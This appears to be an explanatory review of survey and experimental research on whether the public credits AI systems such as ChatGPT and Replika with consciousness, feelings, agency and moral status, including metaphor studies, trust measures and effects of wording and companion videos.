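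The prompts invited such stories, however, so we cannot tell from the accounts how common the encounters were. The most popular choice in the survey about feeling and resemblance was the case of mistaken identity, which requires only a good imitation. Even in that survey, participants apparently pictured an AI that had a personality and could plan, but had little capacity to suffer. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI they had described an average of 3.42 for its ability to plan actions, 3.25 for having a personality, and 1.92 for its ability to experience emotional pain or pleasure.

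A few people go much further. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* uses the case to show that technical expertise does not prevent people from mistaking fluent talk for consciousness. It also cites research finding that people see more consciousness in a chatbot that expresses self-doubt (as in "I might be wrong"), adopts an emotional tone or refers to its own past.

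### Asking whether ChatGPT is conscious

In mid-2023, Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and Steve Fleming, a neuroscientist at University College London, surveyed 300 US residents, chosen to roughly match the population in age and gender. They published the results in 2024 as *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". The rating was for what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it feels like to be that system. Participants also rated other capacities, such as planning, reasoning and feeling emotions, and said how often they used ChatGPT.

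One third chose 1, and 67 percent chose a higher number. In an interview for Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*, Colombatto said this was surprising because ChatGPT was only text on a screen, without even a voice like Siri's. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* later surveyed 1,736 people in Poland using a 1 to 100 scale and found that 74 percent attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT, so the result is not limited to Americans. Older and more educated Poles were slightly more skeptical.

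Frequent users of ChatGPT also gave it higher ratings for consciousness. Colombatto and Fleming had expected the opposite, on the theory that people who use something every day come to see it as a tool. Colombatto told Imprint that they do not know whether frequent use makes ChatGPT seem conscious or the belief comes first. A University of Waterloo statement goes further, quoting Colombatto as saying that "a conversation alone" can lead people to think that something very different from them has a mind. The survey can't show whether this is true, because participants read about ChatGPT during the study but did not talk to it.

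### What a rating above the minimum means

People who rate ChatGPT slightly above the minimum may be expressing uncertainty rather than belief. Only one of the hundred possible answers counts as a denial, so someone who is 95 percent sure that ChatGPT feels nothing might reasonably choose 5 and be counted among the 67 percent. The survey therefore doesn't support Colombatto's claim, in the University of Waterloo statement, that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality", or the claim in Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* that most people believe ChatGPT has conscious experiences just like humans.

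How much this matters depends on how far above the minimum people answered. In a later sample of 410 Americans who used the same scale, 43 percent chose the minimum, the average answer was 21.5, and the median was 6 (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*). With a cutoff at 50 instead of 2, a minority of them would have counted as crediting ChatGPT with consciousness.

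These figures also weaken the objection. If 43 percent of the sample answered 1 and the overall average was 21.5, everyone else averaged about 37. That is still on the skeptical side of the scale, but too high to be only a polite refusal to say "never". Read as a probability, it means a better than one-in-three chance that ChatGPT has experiences. People who believe that may not picture a humanlike agent, but they don't confidently picture an unfeeling calculator either.

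However, people may not have meant their numbers as probabilities. Live Science describes the scale as a measure of confidence, with 100 as absolute confidence that ChatGPT is conscious. Colombatto told Imprint that the answers were degrees of consciousness, ranging from "a little bit of consciousness" to as much as a human has. So someone who answered 30 could have thought that ChatGPT probably has no experiences, or that it certainly has faint ones, as some people believe insects do. The word "clearly" in the labels at the ends of the scale suggests that it measures confidence, but respondents could still have used it to rate degrees of consciousness.

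Non-experts may also understand "conscious" differently from philosophers, and what they take such words to mean can depend on the other questions they are asked. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* reports four studies in which 719 people in the UK read about humans and machines that were more or less sensitive to their surroundings. Participants rated both humans and machines as more aware the more sensitive they were, but the machines' ratings hit a ceiling when participants also had to rate consciousness. People seem willing to call a machine aware in a loose sense until another question brings a stronger sense to mind.

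The scale is better for comparing ratings than for counting how many people believe ChatGPT is conscious. People who rated ChatGPT higher for consciousness also tended to rate it higher for capacities such as happiness and hope, so the ratings do reflect a difference in how people see it. But the ratings for different capacities fit poorly with the view that people picture a humanlike agent. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and only 12 on ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. On average, people pictured something close to a calculator, although most did not rule out consciousness.

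### Polls from 2026

Pollsters have since asked about feelings and sentience in several ways, with very different results. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, reported in Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68 percent agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". Respondents might have agreed because they believe animals have feelings, so the result is almost no evidence of what they believe about robots.

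The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked about personal experience instead. *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that in its surveys of people in more than 70 countries, 36.3 percent said they had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The question combines two experiences, and feeling understood is much more common than sensing that an AI is conscious, since a good novel can make a reader feel understood. The answers still suggest that AI seems more conscious when it adapts, for example by gradually changing its tone or asking an unprompted question. Such behavior convinced 58.3 percent of people, while programmed statements of empathy convinced 36.5 percent. Skeptics rarely discussed the behavior and objected that a bot could not possibly be conscious.

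*People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports the newest poll, in which about 17 percent of 1,344 US adults thought that some current AIs are sentient. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes to the moral status of animals and machines, ran the survey in November 2026. The 17 percent figure is far below 67 percent, but the two findings are compatible, because someone who rates ChatGPT at 30 out of 100 has no reason to say that sentient AI already exists.

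In the same survey, almost 70 percent of respondents agreed that "most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*). Respondents who suspect that a chatbot feels something may therefore expect their friends and family to disagree, and some may not tell a pollster about the suspicion.

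## The view that the picture depends on the system and the question

Survey results can be cited as evidence that the public pictures either a humanlike agent or a calculator. In the U.S., 67 percent of people would not rule out that ChatGPT is conscious, but only about 17 percent say sentient AI exists. On a third view, neither result reflects a settled picture, because most people don't have one. They know a few products, remember some films and have a general sense of what machines are like, and they put together an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. A person could then credit "AI" with some feeling, ChatGPT with hardly any and a robot dog with a little more, without contradicting themselves.

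This view predicts that people's answers will shift when researchers ask about a different system or word the question differently. Few researchers have tested this, because most social science models treat AI as a monolith, as Pauketat (2026) notes in *2025 End of Year Summary*. But there are now enough surveys with different systems and wordings to compare their results.

### The AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute began tracking Americans' views of AI in 2021 with its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the first results, from waves in 2021 and 2023 and a 2023 supplement, with 3,500 respondents in all. The institute balances its samples to the US census by age, sex, region, race and ethnicity, education and income, so they resemble the adult population more closely than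 the online volunteers in most experiments do.

Respondents rated the mental capacities of robots and AIs from 0 to 100. In 2023, the averages were 67.1 for thinking analytically, 53.8 for being rational, 36.8 for experiencing emotions and 36.5 for having feelings. Mind perception had risen significantly since 2021. Respondents gave lower ratings to large language models than to robots and AIs in general, even though language models can hold a conversation.

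These figures give some support to both earlier views. Thinking scored about 30 points higher than feeling, as one would expect if people picture a calculator. But the feeling score of 36.5 is well above zero, and people credited AI with more of a mind than the researchers had predicted in forecasts registered before the 2021 wave. The low forecasts are weaker evidence, because they show only what the researchers expected of the public.

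An average of 36.5 also need not reflect any one person's view. The survey asked whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient, and in 2023, 18.8 percent of respondents said yes, 42.2 percent said no, and 39.0 percent were not sure. If everyone who said no had rated AI's feelings at 0, everyone who was unsure at 50, and everyone who said yes at 90, the average would have been 36.4. People probably didn't answer so neatly, but the example shows that the average could arise even if nobody pictured AI as having modest feelings.

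The large "not sure" group is the best evidence in AIMS for the third view, and its size has hardly changed. In the 2024 wave, 17 percent of 1,099 respondents said that sentient AI exists, 45 percent said that it doesn't, and 38 percent were not sure, according to Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. Asked whether sentient AI is possible, 40 percent were not sure, 35 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. Many of the unsure respondents were probably answering a question that they had never considered, since 48 percent of the whole sample reported no experience with robots or AI, not even a conversation about them with a friend. Others may have thought hard about machine consciousness and decided that nobody knows.

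The mind ratings don't seem to have kept rising after 2023. The four ratings from that year average 48.6, while the combined mind score in the 2024 wave was 45.6 before weighting. The researchers advise caution about trends between waves, and weighting alone could explain a difference this small. The institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025.

### Fourteen AIs, a rock and a chimpanzee

AIMS mostly asks about robots and AIs as a group. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, instead asked about 14 particular AIs and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. The AIs included ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the robot puppy Jennie, and Cicero, Meta's program for playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They recruited 975 Americans through Prolific, a website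 for paid studies. Each participant saw 13 of the 26 entities in random order, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

Participants rated every entity from 0 to 100 on four traits, with two questions for each. For agency, they rated the entity's capacity to make plans and work toward goals, and its capacity for self-control. For experience, they rated its capacity for physical or emotional pain and its capacity for pleasure. For moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, they rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, they rated how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves.

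The table shows where three of the AIs fell. "Level with" means that the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

| | Agency | Experience | Moral agency | Moral patiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | above a hard drive, below a chicken | level with a rock | level with a cat | above a rock, below an ant |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving car | level with a chicken | level with a Roomba | level with a chimpanzee | above a rock, below an ant |
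| Replika | above a hard drive, below a chicken | slightly above a rock, far below an ant | above a cat, below a chimpanzee | above a rock, below an ant |

All 14 AIs scored near the bottom on experience. The Roomba averaged 4.9 and the robot puppy, which moves and whimpers like a real one, averaged 16.9, compared with 96.9 for an adult human. A plate averaged 3.6. Participants presumably don't think plates have experiences, so a few points may reflect careless clicks or a reluctance to choose the extreme. This is a reason not to treat a rating of 3 or 5 out of 100 for ChatGPT's consciousness as a belief that it is conscious.

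Agency varied more, from 21.9 for the robot puppy to 39.4 for Cicero, with the chatbots in the middle. Even Cicero scored below an ant and about the same as a human toddler.

The widest differences were in moral agency, where the Roomba averaged 23.2 and the Tesla 54.6. Participants held the car about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, but thought it no more capable of pain or pleasure than a vacuum cleaner. So people can blame a machine they picture as feeling nothing. People also don't blame machines simply in proportion to how well the machines plan. Cicero had the highest agency of any AI, but participants rated only the Roomba and the game-playing program AlphaZero lower in moral agency. Across the AIs, perceived agency and experience together accounted for only 11 percent of the variation in moral agency.

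Ladak and colleagues suggest that the kind of harm a system can do matters as well. A car can kill someone, and a chatbot that offers emotional support can do psychological damage, but a program that plays Diplomacy can do neither. A simpler explanation is that participants were blaming Tesla, the company. The researchers' additional analysis made this seem unlikely, but they did not ask about owners and makers separately, so they could not rule it out.

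These results support only part of the third view. People distinguish between systems when asked about blame and, to some extent, planning, but when asked about feeling they treat a chess program, a voice assistant and a self-driving car almost alike. Ladak and colleagues describe the AIs as a distinct cluster with low to moderate agency and low experience, which is close to the calculator picture. Many participants were unfamiliar with some of the systems and had little more than two sentences of description to go on, yet descriptions that mentioned empathy, as Replika's did, raised the ratings for feeling only a little.

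### Why the surveys disagree

On the same 0 to 100 range, Americans rated the feelings of "robots/AIs" at 36.5 in one study and the capacity of 14 actual AIs for pain and pleasure at between 5 and 17 in another. The difference between the two studies is larger than the difference between any two of the AIs. Several explanations are possible, and more than one is probably right.

The most obvious explanation is that the two studies asked about different things. A general category leaves room for machines that don't exist yet or exist only in films. When AIMS asked how much moral concern people have for various types of AI, humanlike robots and digital copies of human brains received the most, and video game characters received the least. A respondent who has a copied brain in mind has good reason to rate the feelings of "AIs" above zero. Two comparisons within AIMS support this explanation,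 and they are more convincing than comparisons between studies because the same survey produced both numbers. Respondents gave language models a lower rating, and according to Ladak and colleagues, only 10 percent believed that ChatGPT is sentient, about half as many as believed that some existing AI is. The rest of the believers must have had another system in mind, perhaps one they had seen in the news or one they assume a company is hiding.

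Ratings may also depend on which other entities people rate. Someone who rates only ChatGPT has no fixed standard for what 30 out of 100 means, but someone who also rates a cat, a crab and a toddler has to leave room for them on the scale. If they give an ant 40 for its capacity to feel pain, they have to give ChatGPT much less. This would explain why ChatGPT was rated about as low as a rock in the 26-entity study but averaged 21.5 for consciousness when people rated it alone. None of these studies randomly assigned participants to rate ChatGPT with or without animals, so the effect of the comparison is a guess.

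The answer options explain much of the apparent conflict over consciousness. AIMS let people answer "not sure". The scale for ChatGPT's consciousness did not, so most unsure people probably chose a number above the minimum. In 2023, 57.8 percent of AIMS respondents answered either "yes" or "not sure" on whether any AI is sentient, very close to the 57 percent who chose a number above the minimum in the 2025 study by Colombatto and colleagues. The closeness is partly luck, since the two questions concerned different systems and different capacities. But it suggests that the headline figures of 67 percent and 17 percent differ mainly because the surveys counted undecided people differently.

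The studies also define their terms differently. AIMS defined sentience by positive and negative experiences, while the consciousness scale was about whether there is something it feels like to be ChatGPT. A being could be aware of colors without enjoying or disliking them, so someone could consistently believe that ChatGPT is slightly conscious but not sentient. The 26-entity study included a question about pain, which is a stricter test still, because the word suggests a body and a chatbot has none. "Having feelings" is looser, and some people may apply it to software that only sounds cheerful.

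Studies also differ in what they mean by "agency". Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people to rate the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other beings. They rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience. Ladak and colleagues' participants put ChatGPT's agency below a chicken's, but they were asked about making plans, working toward goals and exercising self-control. A chicken looks for food and avoids foxes without anyone prompting it, whereas ChatGPT, at least as that study described it, reads text and responds. People could reasonably believe both that ChatGPT is cleverer than a chicken and that it does less on its own initiative. Both studies found that people think ChatGPT feels very little.

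Finally, the studies differ in their participants. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people on Prolific as well as to the census-balanced sample, and the two groups' answers differed significantly on 82 percent of the items. In the Prolific group, 11 percent said that sentient AI exists and 64 percent said it doesn't, compared with 17 and 45 percent of the balanced sample. The Prolific group was more educated and more liberal, and 64 percent of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29 percent of the balanced sample.

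Researchers often correct for such differences statistically, but that didn't help here. People with more exposure to AI generally credited it with more of a mind, so the Prolific group should have given higher ratings. It gave lower ones, for reasons the researchers did not measure. Since Ladak and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, their figures may understate how much mind Americans in general see in AI. The effect is probably modest, because the Prolific group's combined mind score was only about five points lower, while the two studies' ratings of feeling differ by nearly 20 points even for the robot puppy, which scored highest of the 14 AIs.

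### What the word changes

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) also tested the effect of the name alone in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, which compared ten terms for software that makes or supports decisions about people. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated "artificial intelligence" at 2.39 for human-likeness, "robot" at 1.90 and "computer" at 1.65. Perhaps "robot" scored lower than "artificial intelligence", even though a robot can have a face and arms, because it makes people think of a factory or a vacuum cleaner, while "artificial intelligence" refers to a mental quality that they associate with humans. All three averages are below the middle of the scale, so the name affects how humanlike the machine seems but doesn't persuade people that it resembles a person.

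The term also affected how complex, trustworthy and fair people judged a system to be. Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term can affect whether a finding replicates. If one team finds that people distrust an "algorithm" that assigns work, and a second team repeats the experiment with an "AI" and finds less distrust, public attitudes may have changed, or the difference may come only from the wording. This is a problem for much of the evidence on the calculator picture. Castelo and colleagues wrote about algorithms, Bigman and Gray described a supercomputer, and Myers and Everett described an AI adviser, so part of the difference between their results may come from vocabulary. AIMS asks about "robots/AIs", which combines two terms that people rate differently, so its answers cannot show which one a respondent had in mind.

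In two studies, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, compared "algorithm" with "chatbot" as names for a system that helps people make decisions. Participants consistently preferred "algorithm", which fits the idea that people want a calculator when they need an answer. But "chatbot" may also remind people of customer service programs that fail to understand complaints, so participants may have been judging the reputation of chatbots rather than how humanlike the system seemed.

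Longer descriptions of a system don't always have more influence than a name. Stone had people read a news story about language models that used either humanlike or computational metaphors, and the choice of metaphor made no difference to how they rated the models' mental capacities. Chen and colleagues, however, raised such ratings with a short video that presented language models as companions. The video may have been more vivid than the news story, or more explicit about what a companion does.

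## Whether chatbots changed the picture

If a label or a short video can change how people rate a machine's mind, the public's picture of AI may also have changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people had their first real conversation with a machine. In the AIMS survey, Americans attributed more of a mind to robots and AIs in 2023 than in 2021, but two measurements are not enough to establish the cause. People may have changed their views because they used chatbots. They may also have picked up a new way of talking about AI from advertisements, news stories and friends, which could affect even someone who has never used ChatGPT.

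### A record of metaphors

Cheng and colleagues collected the most detailed record of public views of AI after ChatGPT's release. They recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific from May 2023 to August 2024, although they lost four of the sixteen months to technical problems. Respondents read that some people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts, then completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words. The researchers told them that they wanted to know how people were thinking and that the metaphor did not have to be accurate.

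Paid respondents sometimes have a chatbot write their answers, which would spoil a study of what people think about chatbots. Cheng and colleagues blocked copying and pasting. They also asked ChatGPT the study's question 100 times and removed 276 answers that closely resembled its replies, which left 11,790 metaphors.

To sort the metaphors, the researchers used software that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then groups similar texts into clusters. It found 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. For example, they combined metaphors about stringing ideas together with metaphors about a chef combining ingredients, and called the group "synthesizer". About nine in ten metaphors fitted one of the groups.

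People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), to a brain (10 percent) or to a search engine (9 percent). Another 8 percent compared it to an assistant, 8 percent to a robot and 7 percent to a computer. More dramatic comparisons were rare. Two percent compared AI to a friend, 1 percent to a god, and half a percent, or 57 people, to a thief.

The metaphor groups do not divide neatly between the calculator picture and the humanlike picture. One respondent who compared AI to a brain wrote that it "operates without emotions", while someone else making the same comparison might be crediting it with an inner life. Cheng and colleagues therefore needed to score each metaphor as well as group it.

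### How a metaphor becomes a score

To decide whether a metaphor was humanlike, the researchers replaced "AI" with a blank and used RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, to estimate how likely various words were to fill it. They counted the metaphor as humanlike if "he" and "she" together were more likely than "it". For "AI is a teacher", the probabilities might be 30 percent for "he", 20 percent for "she" and 2 percent for "it" (these figures are invented), so the metaphor would count. For "AI is a library", "it" would be much more likely than "he" or "she", so the metaphor would not count. The researchers then reported the percentage of humanlike metaphors in each month.

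The researchers used a different method to score the metaphors for warmth and competence. They started from published lists of 6,180 words that people associate with high or low warmth or competence. The software that grouped the metaphors also gave each word a position based on its meaning. Subtracting the average position of the cold words from that of the warm words gives a direction from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth score is how closely its position lines up with that direction, from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same). A fairy godmother who is there to help scored as warm, and a "shoddy thief" as cold. Competence scores work the same way.

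### What rose and what fell

Over the period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent. The average warmth score rose by 41 percent, while the average competence score fell by 8 percent. The table lists the groups that reliably became more or less common. The last column gives the correlation between a group's monthly share and time, which measures how steady a trend was but not how large.

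| AI is like a | Share of all metaphors | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
| teacher | 3% | 0.75 |
| friend | 2% | 0.75 |
| robot | 8% | 0.70 |
| god | 1% | 0.64 |
| assistant | 8% | 0.60 |
| child | 4% | 0.60 |
| search engine | 9% | −0.63 |
| mirror | 4% | −0.70 |
| synthesizer | 3% | −0.91 |
| computer | 7% | −0.92 |

(For mirrors, one of the paper's own tables gives a rise of 0.69, but its text and chart both give a fall.)

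The public seems to have moved from the calculator picture toward the humanlike one, since comparisons to a computer declined most steadily in the table. This shift also explains the fall in average competence scores, because computers, synthesizers and search engines are three of the four groups that scored highest for competence. The average was bound to fall as people replaced these comparisons with friends and assistants, even if nobody thought AI was getting worse at its job. The shift was incomplete, because neither the tool group, which includes comparisons to a calculator, nor the brain group showed a reliable trend.

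The 34 percent increase in humanlike metaphors is a relative rise, so it sounds larger than the change in people's answers. In the paper's chart, the monthly share of these metaphors is roughly between 20 and 30 percent. A share that starts at 22 percent and rises by 34 percent ends at about 29.5 percent, so the increase was probably 7 or 8 percentage points. Around seven in ten respondents still compared AI to something that the software classed as not human. The rise in warmth was also small in absolute terms. Average scores were about 0.08 to 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a 41 percent rise is about 0.03.

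### What the rise could mean

Different people answered each month, so the data cannot show that any individual came to see AI as more humanlike, or that using a chatbot caused such a change. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future studies follow the same people over time. They also began collecting responses six months after ChatGPT's release, too late to record how people described AI before ChatGPT was available.

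The racial makeup of the sample also changed. White respondents fell from 73.8 percent of the first sample to 62.8 percent of the last, and non-white respondents gave more humanlike metaphors on average. This shift may explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Even if non-white respondents had been 20 percentage points more likely to give a humanlike metaphor, an 11-point shift would have added only about 2 points to the overall share, compared with the 7 or 8 that need explaining. The shortage of older Americans is a bigger problem with the samples. Cheng and colleagues describe them as nationally representative, but people aged 65 or over never made up more than 2.7 percent of a month's respondents.

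A harder problem is that a metaphor can score as humanlike without implying an inner life, as the comparison to a professor showed. The friend group had the highest share of humanlike metaphors, but one person in it compared AI to a genius friend "who doesn't have a high emotional capacity", which is close to the calculator picture. Comparisons to an animal, such as a dog learning tricks, also counted as humanlike more often than comparisons to an assistant, presumably because people call a dog "he" or "she". So the scores seem to measure whether people compare AI to a living creature rather than whether they think it has feelings.

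The warmth score has a similar weakness, since a metaphor can score as warm because it suggests helpfulness, as comparisons to a library probably did. The paper gives a robot "that can learn over time" as an example of a warm metaphor, though most people would call that description neutral.

People's idea of what AI is for may have changed more than their idea of what it is. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly to look things up in 2023 might have called it a search engine, and after a year of asking it to edit letters and explain homework might call it an assistant or a teacher. The AIMS survey, which asks about feelings directly, found little sign that mind ratings continued to rise after 2023, which also suggests that the change in metaphors reflected something other than a growing belief that AI has a mind. A new idea of what AI is for could still have consequences, since people ask a teacher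 for things they wouldn't ask a search engine for.

### Metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphor, respondents rated how much they agreed that AI will produce accurate output, will have a positive effect on most people, and will be safe and secure to use. Cheng and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Five more questions measured respondents' willingness to adopt AI, for instance by depending on its decisions or sharing feelings with it.

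The researchers then tried to predict each person's trust, adding information in three steps. They measured success by explained variance, the share of the differences between people that a prediction accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The survey date, respondents' age, gender and race, and how much they used AI tools together gave an explained variance of 0.12. Adding the group that a person's metaphor belonged to raised this to 0.15, and adding the metaphor's scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 0.21. For willingness to adopt AI, the figures were 0.10, 0.13 and 0.18.

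People's single-sentence descriptions of what AI is like added three quarters as much to the explanation of trust as all the background information. But almost four fifths of the variation in trust remained unexplained, and human-likeness contributed only a little. The strongest predictor was how much people used AI, followed closely by the warmth and competence of their metaphors. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it much less.

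The "thief" metaphor shows why these links between metaphors and trust are hard to interpret. People who called AI a thief were mostly complaining that it copies writers and artists or takes people's jobs. They probably chose the word because they already had a grievance, rather than coming to distrust AI because they pictured it as a thief. Similarly, "a wise old friend" may be a compliment from someone who already likes using AI. Respondents also gave their metaphor before rating their trust, and a person who has just praised AI may feel some pressure to rate it as trustworthy. The researchers acknowledge that this order may have influenced the answers.

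Comparisons between groups also suggest that a more humanlike picture of AI does not always go with more trust in it. Women gave more humanlike metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older and non-white respondents gave more humanlike metaphors than younger and white respondents, and trusted AI more.

### Reading a chatbot's answers and talking to one

*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) reports four experiments in which people tended to credit chatbots with more of a mind after brief contact with them. Some participants read short examples of answers from systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA, while others chatted with a system themselves. Participants rated how much agency and experience they thought chatbots have. Perceived agency rose after the contact, but perceived experience rose only in some cases. QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can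 Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026), a column by one of the researchers, describes the results for general readers.

The column shows the direction of these changes but not their size. Colombatto and colleagues cite a finding that as few as three answers from a language model raise people's ratings of its mental capacities.

People with more prior experience of chatbots attributed more mind to them overall, which matches other surveys in which frequent users gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings. People who generally tend to see human qualities in nonhuman things were also more likely to see them in chatbots.

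Reading sample answers sometimes raised the ratings more than chatting did. The column's explanation is that many people asked the chatbot plain factual questions, as they might ask a search engine, and so saw little of the humor, creativity or unusual reasoning shown in the selected examples. If this explanation is right, ordinary use may change people's picture of AI less than a demonstration does, and someone who asks ChatGPT for conversion tables and spelling corrections every day could go on seeing it as a calculator for years.

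Selecting a chatbot's most creative answers also blurs the distinction between using chatbots and hearing about them. The selection is similar to what a company does when it makes an advertisement, or what a friend does when sharing a screenshot of an uncanny reply. An experiment in which people read selected answers is therefore partly a test of how portrayals of chatbots affect people.

Contact with chatbots may also change how people see themselves. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects*, found that people who had seen a language model's answers rated their own minds higher on agency and experience, but thought these qualities less unique to humans. People who see feelings as less unique to humans could later find it easier to attribute them to AI.

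### Three weeks with Replika

These experiments involve a few minutes with a chatbot, but people who form an attachment to one do so over weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to one of two daily tasks. One group chatted with the companion chatbot Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The other spent the same time on word games, such as Wordle and a short crossword. The games were a good comparison because both groups typed alone into an app that offered something new each day. The study was completed by 155 people, 78 in the chatbot group and 77 in the games group.

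On days 7, 14 and 21, participants rated how humanlike they found Replika or the word games by answering 22 questions about its experience, agency, consciousness and resemblance to a human. One item was that Replika "has consciousness of itself". Participants didn't answer these questions on day 1 because they hadn't yet started their daily task.

The study did not measure how humanlike Replika seemed to participants at the start, so it cannot show whether three weeks of conversation made it seem more so. Participants might have rated it the same way after a glance at its website. The comparisons between the two groups over time covered loneliness, wish for company, social health and effects on relationships, but not how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

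On day 1, before they knew which task they would get, participants in the study rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to at that moment. Those who wanted these things more went on to see Replika as more humanlike, with a correlation of 0.40 for their average ratings over the three weeks (0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21). In the games group, the correlation between wanting company and seeing the games as humanlike was only 0.07, which makes it less likely that the Replika result merely reflects some people giving high ratings to everything.

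The games group also attributed some mental qualities to the word games. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that participants did this "perhaps as if it were an opponent in a contest". Few people can seriously believe that a crossword has a mind, so these ratings probably don't express that belief. The same is probably true of the few points that other participants gave a plate for experience.

Unlike wanting company, loneliness at the start of the study had no relation to how humanlike people found Replika (0.03). In *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis, however, Jacobs found that lonelier people tended to credit language models with more experience, though not with more agency, and that the link depended on how much they had used chatbots before. The two results may be compatible. Guingrich and Graziano averaged experience, agency, consciousness and human-likeness into one score,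 which could hide a link that exists only for experience. With 78 people in the chatbot group, their study could also easily have missed a weak link.

Guingrich and Graziano then looked for other predictors among 29 characteristics recorded on day 1. They used two statistical methods, one more cautious about patterns that may be due to chance in a small sample. Both methods identified the wish for company, the belief that AI has agency, and attitudes to robots as predictors. So how people pictured AI before they used Replika helped predict how they pictured Replika. Whether people see a chatbot as humanlike seems to depend partly on what they want and already believe, and not only on the chatbot.

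Because people were randomly assigned to chat or play games, the researchers could attribute one change to chatting. On a scale from 1 to 5, the chatbot group reported wanting company more than the games group did on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but there was no difference on day 1 or day 21. Talking to Replika may have reminded people of company they were missing. People who wanted company more also tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, so each could strengthen the other, but a lasting loop is unlikely because the difference between the groups had disappeared by the third week.

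Participants who found Replika more humanlike also reported that it affected their relationships with family and friends more, usually for the better. The correlation between how humanlike they found it and the positive effects they reported rose from 0.61 on day 7 to 0.71 on day 21. But how humanlike they found it was unrelated to their scores on a standard questionnaire about social health, and the chatbot group as a whole scored no better or worse than the games group.

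### Videos about what a chatbot is

The other explanation for a changing picture is that people learned it from how others describe AI. Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, tested this with the videos that raised people's ratings of language models' mental capacities. The 470 participants had little or no knowledge of AI. The three videos lasted less than five minutes each and shared a narrator, a visual style and much of their script. In the middle, each one presented language models differently:

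- The machine video explained that a language model produces text by predicting the next word.
- The tool video suggested uses, such as summarizing or rewording a text, and gave tips.
- The companion video compared talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

Everyone, including a fourth group that watched nothing, then rated the models on the 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7.

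The companion group's average rating was 3.37, compared with 2.89 for people who had watched nothing. Based on the paper's standard errors, this is a Cohen's d of roughly 0.6, between the conventional thresholds for small and large effects. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference, with averages of 2.80 and 2.90. Perhaps participants already thought of language models as machines or tools before watching, so these videos did little to change their ratings.

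The companion video raised ratings even of capacities it didn't mention. It mentioned only five of the 40, such as having a personality and understanding how others feel, and ratings of those five rose from 4.13 to 5.12. Ratings of the other 35, which included having intentions and telling right from wrong, rose from 2.66 to 3.05. People seem to have taken "companion" as a clue to what else a language model might be like.

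But even the companion group did not see language models as fully humanlike. They rated the models' mental capacities at 5.05 for mind, 3.05 for heart and 2.00 for body, a category that included feeling tired, getting hungry and experiencing joy. People who watched no video gave ratings of 4.58, 2.48 and 1.63. The video made people less emphatic in denying that language models feel, but on average they still denied it. They also gave their ratings straight after watching, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasted.

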